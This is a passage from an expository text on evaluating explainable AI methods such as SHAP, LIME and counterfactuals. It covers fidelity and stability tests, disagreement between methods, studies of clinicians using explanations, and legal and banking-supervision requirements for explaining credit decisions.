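Local fidelity compares an explanation with the model near one case, and global fidelity compares them over all cases. Both are usually averages, so, like the score for the crude sickness rule, they can hide a failure in a small group. If a surrogate agrees with the model on a share $a$ of all cases, its agreement within a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the cases can be as low as

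$$1 - \frac{1-a}{p},$$

or zero if this is negative. With 95% agreement overall, a subgroup containing a fifth of the cases is sure of at least 75% agreement. For a tenth of the cases the guarantee falls to 50%, and for a twentieth it disappears. Errors also tend to collect in small groups, which have little influence on the fit.

Reporting the worst result alongside the average helps. According to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), average scores show typical behaviour, while maximum scores reveal rare but potentially critical instabilities.

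### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features one by one, from most to least important according to the explanation, and records how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. A fast fall in the deletion test or a fast rise in the insertion test is evidence for the explanation.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are related measures of explanations that select a few words from a text. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when those words are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 60% probability of being positive if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and adds 30 percentage points if it contains "moving". A review with all three words gets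 90%. The table compares two explanations that each select one word.

| Selected word | Output with only this word | Output without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 60% | 90% | 30 | 0 |
| moving | 30% | 60% | 60 | 30 |

"Excellent" is the better explanation by sufficiency and "moving" by comprehensiveness. Both measures are working as designed, but they differ because "excellent" alone can produce most of the prediction, while removing it has little effect if "superb" remains.

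A third measure, infidelity, applies to attributions. It is the average squared error when someone uses the attribution to predict how the output will change:

$$E\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution, $s$ is the model's output and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$. In the film review, SHAP with an empty review as the baseline gives each word 30 points. If the test removes one word at a time, this attribution does worse than one that gives 30 points to "moving" and nothing to the other words. If the test removes all three words at once, SHAP's attribution predicts the 90-point fall exactly, while the other predicts a fall of only 30.

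Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral, and that users have to justify it by what the explanation is for.

Like marginal sampling, deleting features can create inputs unlike the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a plainly incorrect heatmap called Fake-CAM that outperforms leading methods on existing tests. One remedy, ROAR, retrains the model without the features in question. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a new model instead of the one in use. A test can also favour tools that work the way it does. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) gives the example of LIME, whose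 procedure closely resembles some perturbation tests.

### Stability

Stability tests check whether an explanation stays the same when it should, for instance when the user runs LIME twice on the same prediction. The result depends on how the tester compares the explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs could produce values that were almost identical by distance but rank different features highest. A tiny change can reverse the order of two features with shares of 0.051 and 0.050, which matters because most people read only the top of the list.

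Some variation in attributions is unavoidable, so testers need to know how much to expect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first measures how much SHAP and LIME attributions vary when only the random seed changes. It then uses this variation as a baseline for judging the effect of dividing a feature into bins.

Explanations can also be too stable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME to 27 wine-quality models, and LIME ranked the same feature first for all of them on practically every test input. SHAP preserved more of the variation between models. The wine data are simple, so the models may really have relied on the same feature, but, as with DLIME, repeatability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) requires a robust method to give similar explanations for similar models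 and different explanations for different ones.

### Models with a known explanation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing tools on models whose workings they know. For XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues built small neural networks that each have one kind of behaviour, such as some features cancelling the effect of others. The researchers set the weights by hand because a trained network may not learn the rule that generated its data. The tests also uncovered a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

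In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use trained models but generate the data themselves so that they can remove a component cleanly. This extends a test in which researchers remove parts such as the wings from artificial pictures of birds. A part's true importance is how much removing it changes the model's output. Miró-Nicolau et al. tested nine explanation methods on images, tables and time series and found significant limitations.

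This standard measures a feature's importance by how much the prediction changes when that feature alone is removed, which is itself a convention. In the film review, removing either "excellent" or "superb" changes nothing, so the true importance of both would be zero. SHAP's shares of 30 points each would count as errors, although they correctly divide the prediction under a different rule. Hand-built models are also much simpler than most trained ones, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a tool will work on a large network.

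### Different tools, one prediction

People who use several tools often get conflicting explanations. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows four tools giving contradictory explanations of a single diabetes prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, but they expected the explanations to match on which features mattered most, the order of those features and the direction of their effects.

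The researchers turned these expectations into six measures. Suppose two tools rank the features behind a loan decision and mark each one with a plus or minus sign to show the direction of its contribution.

| Rank | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | debt (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | years in job (+) |
| 4 | years in job (+) | savings (+) |
| 5 | savings (+) | age (+) |

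The first four measures in the next table use only each tool's top four features.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features that appear in both lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
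| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the full rankings | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 8/10 |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. The researchers took enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation between runs was not the main cause of these disagreements.

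For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82 when each photograph was divided into regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the features were individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because some methods measure slopes and others estimate each input's share of the output. On the tabular data, the slope methods (plain gradients and SmoothGrad) consistently agreed with each other, as did the share methods (integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input). But the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. In the model $2x + y$, with $x = 1$ and $y = 10$, $x$ has the larger slope but $y$ has the larger share if the baseline is zero, and both rankings are right. Sarpong and Commey argue that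 asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions the user prefers.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Kernel SHAP was the most popular choice, at 67%, and gradient times input got 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because it would have led people to reject the correct explanation that the husky classifier relied on snow.

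Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

Faithfulness measures may not reliably show whether an explanation oversimplifies the model either. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, one faithfulness measure correlated moderately with others (about 0.5 to 0.65), but two measures did not correlate with the rest.

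In a study of cancer diagnosis, the best method also depended on the test. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) explains the predictions of three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. GradCAM and GradCAM++ build heatmaps from the gradients in a network's last convolutional layers. For the most accurate network, the table gives each method's overlap with areas marked by pathologists. It also gives the average fall in predicted probability in a deletion test across all three networks. Higher is better in both columns.

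| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Average fall in deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, square patches | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |

GradCAM++ matched the pathologists best, a test of plausibility, while Deep SHAP did best on deletion, a test of faithfulness. The methods still partly agreed, with the overlap between pairs ranging from 0.52 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If two maps highlight areas of equal size, 0.71 means they share 71% of the area. da Silva takes this overlap as evidence that the shared regions influence the networks. It is some evidence, but *How can we trust opaque systems?* warns that methods may agree by chance.

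Explanations can also change because the model changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Perimeter and area, two measurements of the tumour cells, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but a researcher who trained only one model could mistake its ranking for a fact about the disease. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies the same problem in different types of model that make the same predictions.

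### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions, for example about bail or medical treatment, should use readable models instead of explaining black-box models. The argument has five premises, some stronger than others.

Rudin's most important premise is that black boxes are often no more accurate than simple models. She finds little difference between the two when the data have meaningful features and analysts prepare them carefully. An algorithm called CORELS produced three short rules, using only age, sex and prior offences, that predict rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. In a project on power failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. The premise is empirical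 and needs checking for each task. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage for images, though some readability is possible there too. COMPAS is also an awkward example, because Rudin believes it would be readable if its maker published it, so it supports the case against secrecy more than the case against complexity.

Rudin's next premise is that explanations must be wrong, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust it. This is a strong objection to surrogates for a whole model, though reporting the fidelity of each rule weakens it. It doesn't apply to narrower questions, such as whether a lender's model would approve a proposed counterfactual. The lender can check that by running the model, without a complete description of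 it.

The husky and flute heatmaps illustrate the third premise, that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Showing maps for several classes would expose this failure, but each extra map gives the reader more to interpret.

Rudin also points out that decision-makers often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and some may not realize they need to. A published list of inputs would show them what is missing, but they would also need to know how the model weighs the other factors to decide how far to adjust the score.

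The last premise is that complicated systems make human error more likely. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one. This is a good argument for using fewer inputs, but a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

Readable models have drawbacks too. Rudin acknowledges that they can take more expertise and computation to build, but considers a flawed decision worse. da Silva notes that readable image networks require a new architecture and retraining, a practical barrier for hospitals that already use certified models. Readable models also don't guarantee better oversight. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct mistakes.

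Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. That proposal is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that readable models always do as well, and it would produce the evidence needed to check.

### Using SHAP to design a readable model

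Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to explore data. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used one for this purpose in a study of falls. It analysed the records of 220,341 people in Scotland aged 50 or over, of whom 8,489 had a fall or a related injury within a year.

The researchers wanted to improve a Cox model, a standard tool in medicine that multiplies a patient's risk by a fixed factor for each feature. Analysts can add curves and interactions to the model, but they have to specify each one, and 59 features form 1,711 possible pairs. The researchers therefore trained a random survival forest, which predicts the time until an event, and used its SHAP values to decide what to change in the Cox model. An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026),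 describes three rules.

- Drop a feature if its average absolute SHAP value is negligible.
- Add a curve if the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values is weaker than 0.1 in either direction.
- Add an interaction if a feature's SHAP values differ significantly between two groups of patients, such as those under and over 65.

The researchers applied these rules separately to low-risk and high-risk patients, because an average over everyone can hide a factor that matters in only one group. Among low-risk patients, for example, the SHAP values for stroke and antipsychotic drugs differed in opposing directions between the two age groups.

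The rules are rough. The second rule can detect a U-shaped risk but would miss one that rises more and more steeply. For example, if risk grows with the square of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the two is still 0.97. A low average SHAP value also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. But the researchers tested the resulting Cox model on patients they had kept out of the training data, so seriously misleading SHAP values would have shown up as worse predictions.

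The table gives the published results. The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the patient who falls first. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

| Candidate features | Cox model | Parameters | C-index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Baseline | 73 | 0.715 | 0.961 |
| 59 | With SHAP's recommendations | 70 | 0.719 | 0.962 |
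| 409 | Baseline | 423 | 0.713 | 0.846 |
| 409 | With SHAP's recommendations | 129 | 0.722 | 0.952 |

With 59 features, the improvement was real but small, about four more correctly ordered pairs per thousand. The model dropped 15 features and added curves for four others, including age and body mass index. It also added interactions between age and four other features. The benefit was clearer with all 409 features, where the new model predicted better with less than a third of the parameters.

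The earlier version used a different outcome and a larger group of patients, so its scores aren't comparable with the published ones. In that version, the baseline scored 0.805, the forest 0.820 and the improved Cox model 0.815, so the improved model recovered two-thirds of the forest's advantage over the baseline. However, it had 221 interactions, and few people could follow how they combine for a particular patient.

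SHAP's simplifications are less dangerous here, because clinicians would read the Cox model itself and not the SHAP values. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with interaction values. In a forest that predicts the progression of HIV, it found a strong interaction between patients' ability to carry out daily activities and their CD4 immune cell count, which analysts could add to a Cox model. In a breast cancer model with 76 features, it found no important interactions between genes, which supports using a simple Cox model without such interactions.

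## What people and regulators do with these explanations

Even an accurate explanation may not be useful to its reader. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people understand a model, trust it more and make better decisions with it. Someone who understands a model can predict what it will do. Trust is a willingness to rely on the model, which helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust without improving understanding or decisions.

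### Understanding

Even trained data scientists can misread a SHAP plot. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a readable model to look for common problems in machine learning. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and participants often trusted the tools too much.

A more direct way to test people's understanding of a model is to have them predict its output. Hase and Bansal did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using several kinds of explanation for text and tabular data. LIME helped people predict a classifier's outputs on tabular data, but there was little clear evidence that the other methods helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

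There is reason for caution about studies that ask people whether they understand a model. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a neural network. The network predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Attributions had a stronger effect than counterfactuals or if-then rules on everything the study measured, including trust, self-rated understanding and the clinicians' own rankings of the patient's most important measurements. But the network rated all five patients in the study as high-risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong prediction.

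### Trust and acceptance

Many studies measure clinicians' trust in a model but not their decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust in the model. They were rating reports, so the result doesn't show whether the reports would improve their diagnoses.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how much clinicians changed their answers after seeing a model's advice. Each clinician saw the advice alone, with SHAP values, and with SHAP values plus a clinical explanation. The change was scored as weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. A doctor who first answers 2, sees advice of 6 and settles on 5 scores 0.75. Among faculty physicians,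 the average was 0.34 with the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation added. A higher score is an improvement only if the advice is better than the doctor's first answer.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while explanations that were confusing or poorly matched to the task had no effect or lowered it. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), most studies of clinicians had fewer than 25 participants, and explanations often increased mental effort along with trust.

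Readers also differ in the kinds of explanation they want. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of heart clinicians, most liked SHAP for a quick overview and wanted counterfactuals available for doubtful cases, though one clinician didn't know what a SHAP value was.

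### Decisions

Explanations seem to add little to the benefit people get from a model's predictions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw predictions with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who saw only the predictions by just 0.09. If performance follows a bell curve, the first gain would move an average person to about the 70th percentile and the second to about the 54th.

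Even the estimated gain of 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the greatest risk of bias, but 0.05 in the most reliable ones, which is small enough to be due to chance. By type of explanation, the gain was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could also be due to chance, so they don't show that one type is better.

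Large effects in opposite directions can produce a small average, so it matters how people respond when the model is wrong. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level. Adding heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance. Students in the husky-and-wolf test noticed the snow, but a model's fault may be much harder to recognise in a medical image.

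Bihorac also describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians could consult an AI on six written cases. Half received only accurate suggestions and averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score. The others received three suggestions with planted errors and averaged 73.3%, although everyone had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. One flawed suggestion cited a muscle test that the physicians had never been given. The trial shows that bad advice does harm, but it can't separate the effect of the stated reasons from that of the wrong diagnosis.

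### When the same explanation helps and harms

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by comparing several explanations of the same predictions. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the classifier was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

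| Explanation | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People shown written explanations gained the most overall because the classifier was usually right. If people responded the same way to a classifier that was right less than 61% of the time, its predictions and written explanations would leave them worse off. The overall differences between the four groups could be due to chance, but the extra harm from written explanations when the classifier was wrong was statistically significant.

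A separate language model received the classifier's prediction and wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the language model wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. This reason was plausible, but it didn't faithfully describe how the classifier had reached its prediction. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

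Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI predictions alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and predictions with written explanations by about 18, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, but it had little room to fall, so this is weak evidence of the resilience the researchers infer. Better evidence is that the physicians deferred to the AI less often than 320 medical students did on the same task.

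Written explanations helped the physicians judge how reliable their own answers were. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without the AI. But the share of physicians who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they made a diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians to commit to an answer before showing them the AI's.

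### Why the studies conflict

Studies conflict partly because they compare different things. A study that compares explained predictions with no help will usually find a benefit, even if the explanations contribute nothing. An explanation that makes people rely on the model will look helpful if the model is nearly always right, but harmful if the researchers plant many errors. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies that used heatmaps, found that the model's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the design of the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

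Studies also differ in the reader's expertise and the form of the explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats of written explanation and found that they could improve physicians' diagnoses, so the results from dermatology may not apply to every medical task. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to learning and feedback. Without feedback on which predictions were wrong, people have little chance to learn what the explanation of a wrong prediction looks like.

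### A refused loan

People affected by a decision often want to know how to change it, and an attribution may not tell them. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 38 + 2H + 0.5I - 4B,$$

where $H$ is years of credit history, $I$ is income and $B$ is credit card balance, both in thousands of dollars. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. The average applicant scores 70. One applicant scores 40, and the lender refuses the loan.

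| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP value | Change that would win approval on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 2 years | 12 years | −20 | 5 more years |
| Card balance | 5,000 | 3,000 | −8 | 2,500 less |
| Income | 36,000 | 40,000 | −2 | 20,000 more |

The SHAP values are correct. Credit history accounts for 20 of the 30 points separating this applicant from the average one. But the applicant needs only 10 more points, and the easiest way to get them is probably to pay off half the card balance, since waiting for a longer credit history would take five years.

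A counterfactual search answers the applicant's question more directly, but it needs a way to compare a year of credit history with a dollar of debt. If it picks the numerically smallest change, the result depends on the units. Paying off $2,500 counts as 2.5 if the balance is recorded in thousands, which is less than waiting 5 years, but recording the balance in dollars would make the search select waiting instead. Someone has to specify which changes are possible and how hard each one is.

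A different baseline would also change the attribution. Suppose applicants who barely qualify have, on average, 3 years of history, an income of 36,000 and a balance of 3,000, which gives a score of 50. Compared with them, the refused applicant has SHAP values of −2 for history, 0 for income and −8 for the balance. The balance is now the main reason for the refusal, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

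### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal and makes no exception for complex models. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered. The commentary doesn't require a particular method for choosing them, but it gives two examples for scoring systems. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For the formula above, these differences are the SHAP values with the two baselines, so the lender could put either credit history or card balance first.

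The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application, so a notice can meet the requirement without telling the applicant what to do next. Because the notice must name factors the lender actually considered, marginal sampling is safer with SHAP than conditional sampling, which could lead the lender to list a feature the model ignores. A lender that uses LIME would need to check that the main reasons it produces stay the same from run to run.

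European law gives counterfactuals a clearer role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, and the regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In a February 2025 ruling on a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. For the refused applicant, that could mean showing the effect of a lower card balance.

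Because of the word "solely", the restriction may not apply if a person makes the final decision. Ankolekar (2026), writing about medicine, points out that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may only be passing on its conclusion. The same could happen when a loan officer approves whatever the model recommends.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. SHAP or a counterfactual can help explain the model's score, but not what a loan officer did with it.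 The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed.

### Bank supervisors

Supervisors need explanations to check that a bank understands and controls its models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) discusses how far SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can help. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), but its views are the authors' own, not those of the BIS. It lists five limits: explanations can be inaccurate, unstable, or plausible but misleading, they may not hold for a wider group of people, and there is no agreed way to check them.

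The paper also repeats an example from insurance supervisors of using SHAP to explain a premium to a customer, who would learn that driving history had a "40% impact", vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Such percentages sound more definite than they are, because they depend on the comparison group. In the loan example, credit history has a 67% impact compared with the average applicant but only 20% compared with applicants who just qualify. For customers without technical knowledge, the paper suggests a better explanation, such as telling them that their mortgage would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower.

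Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that banks use several explanation methods together, since one may not be informative enough for a complex model. Using several is not enough by itself, because the methods often disagree and the bank must know what each one measures. They also want stricter standards where a model's errors would do more harm, and evidence that a complex model performs better than a simpler one.

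Their boldest proposal is to allow some models that fall short of these standards, provided the shortfall is limited and the model is clearly better than simpler alternatives. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic shut-off for extreme situations. This is a reasonable compromise if supervisors can verify the gain in performance, but the safeguards would not give a refused customer a reason for the refusal.

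The paper suggests restricting models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, either by allowing them only for certain kinds of risk or by applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the result of a standard method. It protects against a model that underestimates risk, even if nobody can explain why. Supervisors would also need training to evaluate the explanations that banks submit.

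Some regulators are building their own tools. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) describes Project Noor, which the BIS started in August 2025 with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The project aims to produce prototypes that turn a model's logic into readable explanations and charts, so that supervisors can assess whether the model's decisions are fair, robust and consistent. It does not set a required standard, and banks remain responsible for explaining their own models.
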